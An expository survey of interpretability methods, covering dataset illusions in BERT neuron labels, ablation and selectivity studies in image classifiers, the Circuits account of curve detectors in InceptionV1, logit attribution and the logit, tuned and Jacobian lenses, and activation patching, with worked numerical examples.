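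Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to the datasets. Each covers a narrow range of language, and BERT's activations for them lie in separate regions, so the ten sentences furthest along a direction in one dataset may not resemble those in another. BERT also gives similar activations to sentences on similar subjects, so the top ten often come from one small cluster and share a topic unrelated to the direction. Ten sentences are also a tiny sample of a dataset like Quora, which had 164,246. The annotators contributed too, since some reported patterns nearly three times as often as others.

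Each of these units is one of the 768 numbers in BERT's final vector at a special token that opens every text, so it belongs to the residual stream, whose axes are largely arbitrary, and is not an MLP neuron. Consistent with this, annotators found patterns for random directions just as often as for single units (82%). In Bau and colleagues' image network, by contrast, rotation destroyed most of the detectors. The BERT experiment is therefore weak evidence against MLP neurons in particular, but the warning about datasets applies to any unit.

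Some directions kept their meaning across datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted the sentences by activation into five equal groups and checked whether the frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily from group to group. Within a single dataset, it did for 23% to 30% of the pairs of units and words. Only about 1.6% of pairs had the same trend in all four datasets, but that is far more than chance would produce. Because this test uses the whole range of activations, it is a better check on a proposed meaning than another list of top examples.

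Using varied text is the obvious precaution against this illusion. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) uses the Pile, a collection of many smaller datasets, to examine neurons that promote one particular next token. Every set of top examples came from at least two of those datasets. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its highest activations in only one kind of text.

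### Whether selective units matter

A correct label still doesn't establish that the network needs the unit. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, tested this on image classifiers. They measured how far each unit favored one class of image:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average on all other classes. A unit that averages 0.9 on cats and 0.1 on everything else scores 0.8. A score of 0 means the unit responds equally to every class, and 1 means it responds to only one.

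Morcos and colleagues then tested whether more selective units mattered more by setting units to zero one at a time and measuring how much the network's performance dropped. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the drop was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. In a simpler network for handwritten digits, the correlation was 0.095, close to zero. Morcos and colleagues warned that studying highly selective units might be a misleading way to understand networks.

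Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy was the wrong thing to measure. They removed a unit that responded to beds from a network that distinguishes 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. With 365 classes, a 23-point loss in one class lowers the average by only 0.06 points. For more than half the units in the last convolutional layer, removing that unit alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points.

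The worst-hit of 365 classes will always lose some accuracy, so Zhou, Sun and colleagues compared removing units with removing random directions, which they obtained by rotating the layer at random, as Bau and colleagues had done. Removing random directions reduced accuracy less in the worst-hit classes. They also found that a unit's selectivity helps predict its largest effect on any single class, although it is a poor predictor of the unit's effect on overall accuracy. The two papers' measurements are compatible, but the reply undermines the broader warning because a unit can be unimportant on average and still matter a great deal for the images it responds to.

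Apart from the problem of redundant information, removing a unit from a finished network has a limitation that neither side had addressed. The network developed with the unit in place, so its removal can't show whether the network had to develop such a unit at all. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, therefore changed the training. They added the average selectivity of all units, $\mu_{SI}$, to the quantity that training minimizes:

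$$\text{loss} = \text{classification error} - \alpha\,\mu_{SI}$$

A negative $\alpha$ penalizes selectivity and a positive one rewards it. In one network, reducing average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. In another, selectivity could be reduced by a factor of about 20 with accuracy dropping only two percentage points. Rewarding selectivity made every network worse. A strong reward cut the first network's accuracy to about 25%, and the second network's accuracy fell even more sharply.

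The selectivity might have moved from single units to combinations of units. To check, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the combinations with the highest selectivity. This maximum also fell, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it barely changed. So an image classifier can do without much of the class selectivity it would normally develop. An ordinary network may still rely on its selective units, though. The network that Zhou, Sun and colleagues damaged had come to depend on its bed unit, while a network that never had one could develop another way of recognizing bedrooms during training.

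Leavitt and Morcos found the evidence from language models hard to reconcile. Dalvi and colleagues reported that ablating neurons selective for linguistic properties did more damage than ablating other neurons, while Donnelly and Roegiest saw little effect from deleting the sentiment neuron. Donnelly and Roegiest deleted it only from a classifier's inputs, which partly explains the conflict.

All three image studies mainly measured selectivity for the classes the network was trained to name. A unit that detects lamps perfectly would score low on that measure, because lamps appear in bedrooms, hotel rooms and offices. Zhou, Sun and colleagues also compared the damage from removing a unit with Bau and colleagues' overlap score, which measures concepts instead of classes. Removing units that matched a concept well also tended to do more damage to the worst-hit class, but the relationship was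 weaker than for class selectivity. They attribute this to such units contributing a little to many classes.

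## From single units to circuits in image models

Top examples and ablations can show what a unit responds to and whether the network depends on it, but not how the unit produces that response. A unit that is active for dog heads might combine eyes, a snout and fur in the right arrangement, or it might only add up patches of fur. Both kinds of unit would respond similarly to most photographs, but only the second would respond strongly to a fur coat. Examining the weights can distinguish them, because the weights determine how the activations of one layer produce those of the next.

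Before 2020, researchers rarely looked at weights beyond a network's first layer. According to *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021), this was because first-layer weights apply directly to the red, green and blue values of pixels, so researchers can display them as a small picture, while deeper weights connect units that researchers have to interpret first. In his 2020 talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah therefore put understanding the units before reading the weights between them.

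Olah's team worked mainly on InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, the image classifier with the dog-fur unit. By the time of the talk, they understood about 3,000 of its roughly 10,000 units quite well, including about 80% of those in the early layers.

### The three claims of *Zoom In*

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues made three claims about neural networks:

- **Features** are the basic units of a network. A feature is a direction, often a single unit, and people can rigorously study and understand it.
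- **Circuits** are sets of features joined by weights, and people can understand these too.
- **Universality** means that similar features and circuits form in different models and on different tasks.

"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" called its claims speculative and compared them to three that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims survive in modern biology, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong.

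The claim about features would be undermined if units that seem to detect objects actually responded to something that merely accompanies them. Skeptics argued at the time that image networks mostly respond to texture. Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, are another difficulty. One in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Such neurons don't refute the claim, because a feature may be a combination of units. But this also makes the claim hard to refute, since a researcher who can't make sense of a unit can always suppose that the real features lie along other directions. Polysemantic neurons also make weights harder to interpret. If two connected neurons each respond to five unrelated things, the weight between them could represent any of 25 connections.

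Claims about circuits are easier to test, because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change. For example, InceptionV1 has separate pathways for dog heads facing left and right. The two pathways inhibit each other over several layers, and later units respond to both orientations. If so, damaging one pathway should affect only animals facing that way. Olah reported that removing the unit for a right-facing head and neck caused the network to misclassify animals facing right.

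Olah and colleagues admitted that they had only anecdotal evidence for universality. They had seen curve detectors in four image networks of different designs, and also in networks trained to recognize places instead of objects. For stronger evidence, researchers would have to show that the features are the same and not just correlated. A fur detector and a dog-body detector, for example, are active on many of the same photographs but are different features. Networks that did a task equally well with unrelated features would count against the claim. Olah mentioned some networks trained to play Atari games as a possible exception, because they seemed largely to lack meaningful features. If universality failed, circuits would still exist, but researchers might have to study every new model from scratch.

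There is now some evidence for one feature outside artificial networks. *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, another article in the Circuits thread, describes fifteen units in InceptionV1 that respond to fine detail on one side of a region and to smooth, blurry patterns on the other. The researchers hadn't expected such units, though they make sense as a way to find an object's edge against an out-of-focus background. *Zoom In* had argued that finding a feature in a brain after it was first seen in an artificial network would be extremely strong evidence for universality. Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, found mouse neurons that respond to a fine texture in one part of their field of view and to a coarse pattern in the other. The match is not exact, because the coarse pattern is fixed for each neuron. It also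 concerns only what the neurons respond to, and provides little evidence about whether similar connections produce the response.

### The evidence that ten units detect curves

The Circuits thread's most detailed example is a family of ten units in mixed3b, an early layer of InceptionV1. They all respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, but each responds most strongly to a different orientation. The network learned to detect curves even though it was trained only to name what was in a photograph.

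Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, tested this description in several ways, mostly on unit 379. Feature visualization produced curves every time, even when the researchers pushed it to produce varied images. Many of the photographs that activated the unit most were of clocks, so the researchers checked whether it was detecting clocks instead. They multiplied each activation in the previous layer by its weight to unit 379 to find how much each earlier unit contributed. The contributions came from the curved outlines in the photographs.

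Strong activations are rare and might give a misleading picture of what a unit usually does. Without seeing the unit's activations, Cammarata sorted more than 800 image patches by hand into curves, imperfect curves, curves in the wrong orientation and patches with no curve. The labels matched the activations well where the activations were strongest. But the unit was active on about 11% of patches, usually weakly, and Cammarata could see no curve in many of the weakly activating patches.

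How much this matters depends on how one counts. Cammarata and colleagues weighted each activation value $a$ by how often it occurs:

$$\text{contribution}(a) = a \cdot p(a)$$

If a unit has an activation of 1 on 10% of patches and 20 on 0.5%, the weak activations are twenty times as common, but each group contributes 0.1 to the average. Measured by contribution to the average, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of unit 379's output. The researchers attributed the rest to misfires and to labelling errors, since the contributions often revealed faint curves that Cammarata had missed. That is plausible, but they arrived at these explanations for nearly half the output after seeing the result.

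Drawn curves gave cleaner evidence because the researchers could control every property. Simple line drawings raised the unit's activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. The unit responded to curves of many sizes and any color, and more weakly to sharp angles. When the researchers rotated a curve, one unit's activation fell as the next one's rose. The family therefore covers most orientations, and other units partly fill the gaps.

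The drawings also showed that changes in angle or curvature too small for people to notice could move the activation by several standard deviations. These units therefore detect curves much less reliably than their name suggests.

### How the weights build a curve detector

InceptionV1 builds up its curve detectors over five layers. Units near the input respond to short edges, later ones respond to lines and small curves, and the layer just before mixed3b contains rougher curve detectors. The curve detectors in mixed3b get most of their input from these earlier curve detectors and from line detectors.

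In a convolutional network, a unit's input comes from a small grid of positions in the previous layer. Here the grid is 5 by 5, so each pair of connected units has 25 weights. If $a_{u,p}$ is the activation of earlier unit $u$ at grid position $p$, the later unit computes

$$z = b + \sum_{u}\sum_{p} w_{u,p}\,a_{u,p}, \qquad \text{activation} = \max(0, z)$$

where $b$ is a constant. A positive weight excites the later unit and a negative one inhibits it.

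Olah and colleagues plotted the 25 weights from an early curve detector to a later one with the same orientation. The large positive weights formed a curve. The later unit is therefore most active when the early unit detects a piece of curve at each point along that path. The weights along the same path were negative when the early detector had the opposite orientation.

The negative weights have a likely purpose. According to Cammarata and colleagues, the early detectors have "echoes", meaning that they also respond weakly to curves that bend the opposite way. The detectors in mixed3b have no echoes. Suppose that an early detector has an activation of 1 for its own curve and 0.3 for the opposite one, that three grid positions lie on the path, that the weights are +2 and −2, and that $b$ is zero. The later unit then gets these inputs:

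| Curve in the image | From the same orientation | From the opposite orientation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 | 3 × (−2) × 0.3 = −1.8 | 4.2 |
| Opposite | 3 × 2 × 0.3 = 1.8 | 3 × (−2) × 1 = −6 | −4.2 |

The negative total becomes an activation of zero. With only the positive weights, the opposite curve would produce an activation of 1.8, and the echo would pass to the next layer.

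*Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) compared four curve detectors oriented 90 degrees apart and found the same pattern of weights in each, rotated to match the curve it detects. A researcher who understands one detector in the family therefore understands most of the others too. The four were chosen for their clean weights, though, and the weights of other detectors in the family are messier.

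These diagrams simplify the network in two ways. They leave out each detector's many small weights, and Voss and colleagues say they don't know how much those matter in general. The researchers also calculated the 25 weights indirectly, because InceptionV1 passes the signal through a narrower layer in between. They multiplied the weights into and out of that layer, ignoring the non-linear step between them, which can hide real connections. For example, some units in mixed3b detect a boundary between fine and smooth texture, whichever side the fine texture is on. Fine texture at a given point excites such a unit in one arrangement and inhibits it in the other, so the multiplied weights cancel out and there seems to be no connection.

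### Writing the weights by hand

For *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues tested the account of the curve detectors by building them without training. Olah described the method as a small Python program that filled in the weights for hundreds of units across five layers. The program followed rules the researchers had found in InceptionV1, such as exciting a curve detector along the path of its curve, but did not copy the trained weights. The resulting network had about 50,000 weights.

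The researchers then showed both networks drawn curves of many sizes and orientations, and the hand-written units responded much as the trained ones did. This is a harder test of an explanation than labelling a unit, because a missing step would probably have left the hand-written units unable to detect curves.

The copy handled variations in color and texture less well, so the rules cover the core of the algorithm but not everything it needs to work on photographs. Some of the small weights that the diagrams omit may account for the difference. Matching behavior also can't prove that two networks use the same method, since different calculations can give the same answer. The evidence that InceptionV1 uses this method comes from its weights, and the hand-written network shows that a method of this kind is sufficient.

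### A car detector from windows and wheels

Circuits deeper in the network combine recognizable objects in a similar way. A unit in the layer mixed4c detects cars. According to Olah and colleagues, it takes input from units for car parts and responds to windows at the top of its grid and wheels at the bottom. Because its weights depend on position, it should respond less strongly to an upside-down car than to an upright one, whereas a unit that simply added up windows and wheels would respond equally to both. The next layer has no dedicated car unit, and the car feature seemed to spread into neurons that mainly detect dogs. The researchers took this as evidence of superposition until Cammarata rejected that reading in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* in 2026.

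### Why language models needed other methods

Researchers could read the curve circuit because a 5-by-5 grid of weights can be viewed as a small picture, and because feature visualization gave every unit in the circuit a recognizable image. Neither method works well for text. A weight between two neurons in a language model is a single number with no shape, and without feature visualization researchers have to rely mostly on lists of the examples that activate a neuron most strongly. Even with pictures, Cammarata and colleagues spent months on the curve family, which they had expected to take a week, though they said they had understood the basics at first glance.

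The connections in a transformer also change with the input, whereas in InceptionV1 the weight between two units at a given distance is the same for every photograph. An attention head calculates from the text how much information to take from each earlier token, so a fixed diagram of the weights can't show how strong these connections are. If a head takes 90% from a particular name in one sentence and 5% in another, the same weights produce a connection 18 times as strong in the first sentence.

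Even the connections that don't involve attention are hard to list. Units in InceptionV1 connect mainly to those in neighboring layers, but every layer of a transformer reads from and adds to the shared residual stream. A neuron in layer 2 can therefore affect one in layer 30 directly. Leaving normalisation aside, the strength of that connection is

$$w_{\text{in}}^{\text{later}} \cdot w_{\text{out}}^{\text{earlier}}$$

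the product of what the earlier neuron adds to the stream and what the later one reads from it. If these vectors are (1, 2) and (2, −1), the product is zero, so the neurons have no direct connection even though both use the same two numbers in the stream. In Llama-3.1-8B, a single neuron in the last layer has 444,416 possible direct connections of this kind, one for every neuron in the 31 layers before it. There are also indirect routes through the attention heads and MLP layers in between.

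Researchers made the problem manageable by starting from a particular text instead of from the weights. Once a model has processed a sentence, its attention percentages and the vectors its components added to the residual stream all have specific values. Researchers can then examine which components raised the score of the word the model predicted.

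## Logit attribution: which parts of the model write the answer

Logit attribution splits the score of a possible next word into the amount each component adds to it directly. This works because a transformer's final vector is the sum of everything its components have added, or "written", to the residual stream, and the model multiplies that vector by a matrix to get the scores.

### Splitting a logit difference

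Suppose a review reads "The acting was superb and the film was", and a researcher wants to know why the model prefers "good" to "bad" as the next word. Let $u_{\text{good}}$ and $u_{\text{bad}}$ be the two words' columns in the unembedding matrix, with the learned scale of the final normalisation already multiplied in, and let $s$ be the number by which that normalisation divides. Leaving out small constant terms, the logit difference is

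$$\text{logit}_{\text{good}} - \text{logit}_{\text{bad}} = \frac{x^{\text{final}} \cdot (u_{\text{good}} - u_{\text{bad}})}{s} = \sum_{c} \frac{c \cdot (u_{\text{good}} - u_{\text{bad}})}{s}$$

The sum runs over the outputs $c$ of all attention heads and MLP layers at the last token position, plus the embedding. Each term is one component's direct contribution. The vector $u_{\text{good}} - u_{\text{bad}}$ is the readout direction. If the model uses LayerNorm, which also subtracts the vector's average, researchers first subtract each component's average, and the terms still add up to the logit difference.

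Researchers usually split a logit difference instead of a single logit because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. A head that raises the logits of "good" and "bad" by 5 each would look important if only the "good" logit were split, but it has no effect on the choice between the two words. However, the result depends on which wrong answer is used for comparison. A head that favors adjectives over nouns may contribute nothing to the difference between "good" and "bad", even though the model would have predicted a noun without it.

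In a simple example, the stream has two numbers, the readout direction is (1, −1), and there are three components, with the embedding left out. The final vector is (2.5, 0.5), and the divisor is its root mean square, 1.80.

| Component | Output | Raw contribution | Divided by 1.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | (2, 0) | 2 | 1.11 |
| Head B | (0.5, 1.5) | −1 | −0.55 |
| MLP layer | (0, −1) | 1 | 0.55 |
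| Total | (2.5, 0.5) | 2 | 1.11 |

A logit difference of 1.11 makes "good" about three times as probable as "bad", since $e^{1.11} \approx 3$. Head A accounts for the whole difference, while the contributions of head B and the MLP layer cancel each other out. The MLP layer supports "good" by lowering the logit of "bad".

The same formula works for a single neuron, whose output is its activation times a fixed vector of output weights. The dot product of those weights and the readout direction shows which word the neuron favors when its activation is positive, and it can be computed without running the model on any text.

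### What a fixed divisor leaves out

Researchers hold $s$ at its original value so that the contributions add up. This doesn't change their signs or relative sizes, but it affects predictions about removing a component. According to the table, removing head B should raise the logit difference from 1.11 to 1.66. But the remaining vector is (2, −1), whose root mean square is only 1.58, so the difference rises to 1.90.

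A component can also affect the answer solely by changing the divisor. If another head added (3, 3) to the example, its contribution would be 3 − 3 = 0. But the final vector would become (5.5, 3.5), and the divisor would rise to 4.61. The logit difference would fall to 0.43, making "good" only about one and a half times as probable as "bad". Logit attribution assigns a contribution of zero to a component that makes the model less confident this way.

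### The logit lens

Researchers can also apply the model's readout to the whole stream partway through the network. nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, called this the logit lens:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. The result is the prediction the model would make if the later layers added nothing. In the worked example, if head A, head B and the MLP layer come in that order, the logit lens gives differences of 1.41, 0.49 and 1.11. The lens divides by the size of the vector at each stage, not its final size, so these differences are not running totals of the contributions in the table.

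nostalgebraist tried the lens on a version of GPT-2 with 48 layers, using the abstract of the GPT-3 paper as the text. Very early layers sometimes gave nonsense. Then came guesses of the right general kind, and the later layers refined them. After "model with 175", for example, an intermediate guess was "million". The model's final prediction was a comma, and the actual next word was "billion". On another text, which repeated the phrase "when people say plasma", the correct prediction of "plasma" appeared only in the last few layers.

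This might not have worked, since each layer could store information in its own format. nostalgebraist suggested two reasons why GPT-2's layers mostly don't. The residual stream carries each vector forward unchanged unless a layer adds to it, and training penalizes large weights, which favors many small changes over a few large ones. nostalgebraist also warned that activations may contain information that a list of likely next words can't show.

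### The tuned lens

How well the logit lens works depends heavily on the model. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) that it often failed on the GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT models. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, the lens's top prediction was often the word the model had just read rather than a plausible next word.

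Even where the readouts looked sensible, they systematically favored some words. Belrose and colleagues averaged each word's probability over many texts and compared the averages at each layer with those of the final output. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two differed by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence. By comparison, the final outputs of two Pythia models, one about 75 times the size of the other, differed by only 0.0068 bits. A word's probability may therefore rise through the layers because the lens was biased against it earlier, rather than because later layers added evidence for it.

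One cause is that later layers add something other than zero on average, and the logit lens leaves this out. Another is that the way the stream represents information drifts from layer to layer. The tuned lens corrects for both with a matrix $A_\ell$ and a constant vector $b_\ell$ for each layer:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

Belrose and colleagues trained the tuned lens to match the model's own final prediction at every layer, rather than the word that actually came next, which made the lens less likely to learn things the model hadn't. The tuned lens was much less biased than the logit lens and predicted the next word better in every model family they tested. They also looked for the directions in the model's activations that most affected the tuned lens. Removing these tended to change the model's output disproportionately too, so the lens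 was at least partly using the same information as the model.

But a good prediction of the final answer can hide how the model reaches it. Gurnee and others at Anthropic raised this problem in July 2026, when they introduced an alternative.

### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) compared lenses on prompts that require an unstated intermediate step. In one, the model had to arrive at "Mars" before it could answer "red". The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through the network onwards. A tuned lens can learn to infer from early signals what kind of word the answer will be, then output the most likely word of that kind. In the first third of the network, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from the constant $b_\ell$, which is the same for every input.

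Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, measures the effect of a layer on the final one instead of training a predictor. A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities, each giving how much one number in the final stream changes when one number in an earlier layer changes slightly. The lens averages these tables over about a thousand texts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{JLens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

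Here $t$ is the position of the activation, and $t'$ is the same position or a later one. The readout therefore lists words that the activation generally makes the model more likely to produce, at that position or later in the text.

Suppose a layer stores "spider" as (0, 1), but the output direction for "spider" is (1, 0). The logit lens gives it a score of zero. If the later layers add twice the second number to the first, then

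$$J_\ell = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_\ell \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the score for "spider", leaving normalisation aside, is 2. The logit lens is the special case in which $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, which changes nothing.

*J-Space* (2026), an explainer published on Hugging Face, compares the J-lens and the logit lens on Gemma 3 4B, a 34-layer model, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the J-lens, "spiders" appears at layer 21 and ranks first at layers 22 to 24, before words such as "legs" replace it at the top. With the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29.

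Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues tested this on six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts. The J-lens recovered those concepts best on every set, although its lead over the logit lens was small on two. On questions with several steps, removing the J-lens direction for the intermediate concept from the model changed the output about twice as much as removing the direction from either of the other lenses. In another test reported in *J-Space*, they swapped one concept for another, such as France for China. The model's answer changed to match in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. The directions therefore affect the model's reasoning but often don't determine its answer.

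Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues then argued that these directions form something like the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists propose for the brain. The lens can be useful even if that comparison is wrong. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, an outside assessment that Anthropic requested, makes much the same point.

The J-lens is the worst of the three lenses at predicting the next word, and its inventors think this is because it measures something else. This helps explain a negative result on much smaller models. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, by a self-described beginner, found that the logit lens ranked the model's next word higher at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small. The J-lens also did worse on words up to five positions ahead, where it should have had an advantage. The replication used at most 150 texts to fit the J-lens, but the small number may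 not be the reason, since ten were enough for it to beat the other lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, and nobody has yet established how well the J-lens works on small models.

### Cleaner readouts from early layers

In roughly the first third of a network, J-lens readouts are mostly noise. These layers may contain nothing the lens is designed to find, or errors may build up as the lens works backwards from the final layer. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* supports the second explanation. The R-lens changes how the sensitivities are computed, partly by treating the normalisation divisor as a constant, as logit attribution does. On a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, "Japan" appeared at layer 2 with the R-lens and at layer 14 with the J-lens. The R-lens had no advantage on the smallest models tested.

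In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) described the J++ lens in *Circuits Updates*. It includes these changes and addresses another source of noise. The J-lens weights every token position in its sample equally, although some produce very noisy sensitivities. The J++ lens sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, computes a Jacobian for each cluster, and combines the Jacobians using learned weights. In practice, the weights mostly discard clusters that give poor readouts. The lens also filters out words that keep appearing for no good reason. In Ayonrinde and Lindsey's tests, it recovered intermediate concepts more reliably than the J-lens or the R-lens.

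### How the lenses can mislead

The lenses differ in what they put in place of the remaining layers:

| Lens | Replacement for later layers | Main assumption | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | Nothing | Every layer uses the same directions as the output | Noise or the input word in early layers |
| Tuned | A map trained to match the final prediction | The final prediction is what matters | The answer appears in place of the steps towards it |
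| Jacobian | The average effect of small changes | An average over many texts fits this text | Noise in early layers, and fragments of longer words |

The J-lens gives fragments of words because it has one direction for each token. When Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues applied it to a text about blackmail, it gave "black". The J-lens also can't show how concepts relate. If "spider", "legs" and "eight" all appear, the reader has to guess how they are related.

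Fitted lenses also depend on the texts used to fit them. In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) fitted one Jacobian lens on English text and another on Chinese, then applied both to the same activations of Ministral-3-8B. At one layer, the two lenses gave different top words for every prompt. Refitting a lens on other text in the same language changed the top word at that layer for at most 10% of prompts. Researchers have used such readouts as evidence that models process other languages in English, but the language of the top word may instead reflect the language of the fitting text.

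The two lenses had more in common than their top words suggest. He and colleagues broke the scores down into features shared by many words, and at one layer the same feature contributed most to both top words for up to 78% of prompts. Shared features can also help with ambiguous words such as "bug". A model has a single output direction for the word, so its lens score alone can't distinguish the insect from the software fault.

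### Shares of a logit are not shares of a probability

The contributions in logit attribution add up to a logit difference and should not be treated as percentages of the model's probability. With only two possible words, adding 2 to a logit difference of 0 raises the favored word's probability from 50% to 88%, but adding 2 to a difference of 4 raises it only from 98.2% to 99.8%. A component with the same logit contribution in two texts can therefore change the probability much more in one than in the other.

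Nguyen (2026), in *IG-Lens*, splits the probability itself among the layers. The derivation adds up the probability's sensitivity to small changes along a path from each chosen layer to the next. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the total equals the difference between the two ends of the path, so a layer's share is just the change in the logit-lens probability:

$$\text{share of layer } \ell = p_\ell - p_{\ell-1}$$

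These shares add up exactly and include the effect of normalisation. Nguyen applied the method to a small 16-layer Llama model as it answered that the capital of Vietnam is Hanoi. The word "capital" had almost all its probability by layer 12. The last layer alone contributed 0.59 for "anoi", the second part of "Hanoi".

The shares add up exactly, but they depend on the order of the layers. In the worked example, "good" and "bad" both start at 50%. The probability of "good" is 80.4% after head A, 61.9% after head B and 75.2% after the MLP layer, so head B lowers it by 18.5 points. If the MLP layer came before head B and both added the same vectors, head B would lower it by only 11.8 points. Head B's logit contribution would be −0.55 in either order.

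IG-Lens also has the biases of the logit lens, and it leaves out a layer's effects through later layers. Nguyen proposes testing whether removing the layers with large shares hurts the prediction most, but doesn't report results.

### Components that act through other components

Logit attribution also ignores effects that pass through later layers. Suppose an early head adds (1, 1) to the stream in the worked example, and head A produces its (2, 0) only because it reads that vector. The early head's contribution is 1 − 1 = 0, so the method attributes the whole effect to head A, even though removing the early head would remove head A's contribution.

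This affects far more than a few heads. The model predicts the next word from the vector at the last token position, so only outputs added there can contribute directly. In the review, the MLP layers at the word "superb" may do a lot of the processing needed to recognize it as praise, but that information reaches the last position only through attention heads. Logit attribution credits those heads and the components that use the information afterwards, but not the MLP layers at "superb".

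Removing a component with a large contribution also may not have a large effect, since later components may change their outputs and make up for the loss.

### Outputs that later layers erase

A component's output may not even stay in the stream until the end. Elhage and colleagues had suggested in 2021 that some components might clear out information that is no longer needed, because the stream has limited room. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in GELU-4L, a transformer with four layers and a stream of 512 numbers. To measure how much of an output $b$ is still present in the stream $a$, they used

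$$\text{PR}(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2}$$

If a head writes (2, 0) and the stream is later (0.2, 3), the ratio is 0.4/4 = 0.1, so a tenth of the head's output is left in the stream.

For one head in the first layer, the ratio stayed close to 1 until the third layer, where it fell almost to 0. Six of the third layer's eight heads added vectors pointing the opposite way, and together they typically removed about 91% of the first head's output. To check that the six heads were responding to that output, Janiak and colleagues subtracted it from the information those heads copy and changed nothing else. With this change, 91% of the output remained in the stream after the third layer's heads, compared with 12% normally.

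Such a pair appears in logit attribution as two large contributions with opposite signs. Across random texts, the six heads cancelled on average about 61% of the first head's apparent contribution. A researcher who looked only at the first head would greatly overestimate its importance.

To show how misleading this can be, Janiak and colleagues picked words whose output directions lined up with what the head writes. One was "bottom", for which they wrote the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the". The model correctly predicted "bottom", and logit attribution credited the head with a substantial share of the prediction. But when the researchers replaced the head's input with unrelated text, its apparent contribution stayed the same, so it was raising the score of "bottom" relative to "top" regardless of what the text was about. For the other heads with large contributions,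 the same replacement changed the result drastically.

Janiak and colleagues chose these prompts to make the method give misleading results, and they studied one head in one small model, so the experiment can't show how common the problem is. They recommend testing prompts with different correct answers, since a head that always favors the same word will help on some and hurt on others. They also recommend activation patching, which measures how the output changes when a component's activation changes, including any effects through later layers.

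## Activation patching: which parts of the model cause the answer

Logit attribution measures only what components write at the last token position, so it misses the contribution of the MLP layers that process the word "superb" earlier in a review. Activation patching can test those layers too, by copying an activation from one run of a model into another and measuring how much the output changes.

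### The procedure

The method needs two prompts that lead to different answers but differ in only one respect. For the review, the clean prompt could be "The acting was superb and the film was", and the corrupted prompt the same sentence with "terrible" in place of "superb". Both need the same number of tokens, so that each position in one prompt has a counterpart in the other. The researcher then runs the model three times:

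1. on the clean prompt, storing the activations
2. on the corrupted prompt, recording the output
3. on the corrupted prompt again, overwriting one activation with its stored clean value and letting the model compute everything after it as usual.

If LD is the logit difference between "good" and "bad", the usual score is

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

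With logit differences of 3 (clean), −1 (corrupted) and 1 (patched), the recovery is (1 + 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5, so patching this one activation reverses half of the drop in logit difference caused by the corruption. A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the clean result.

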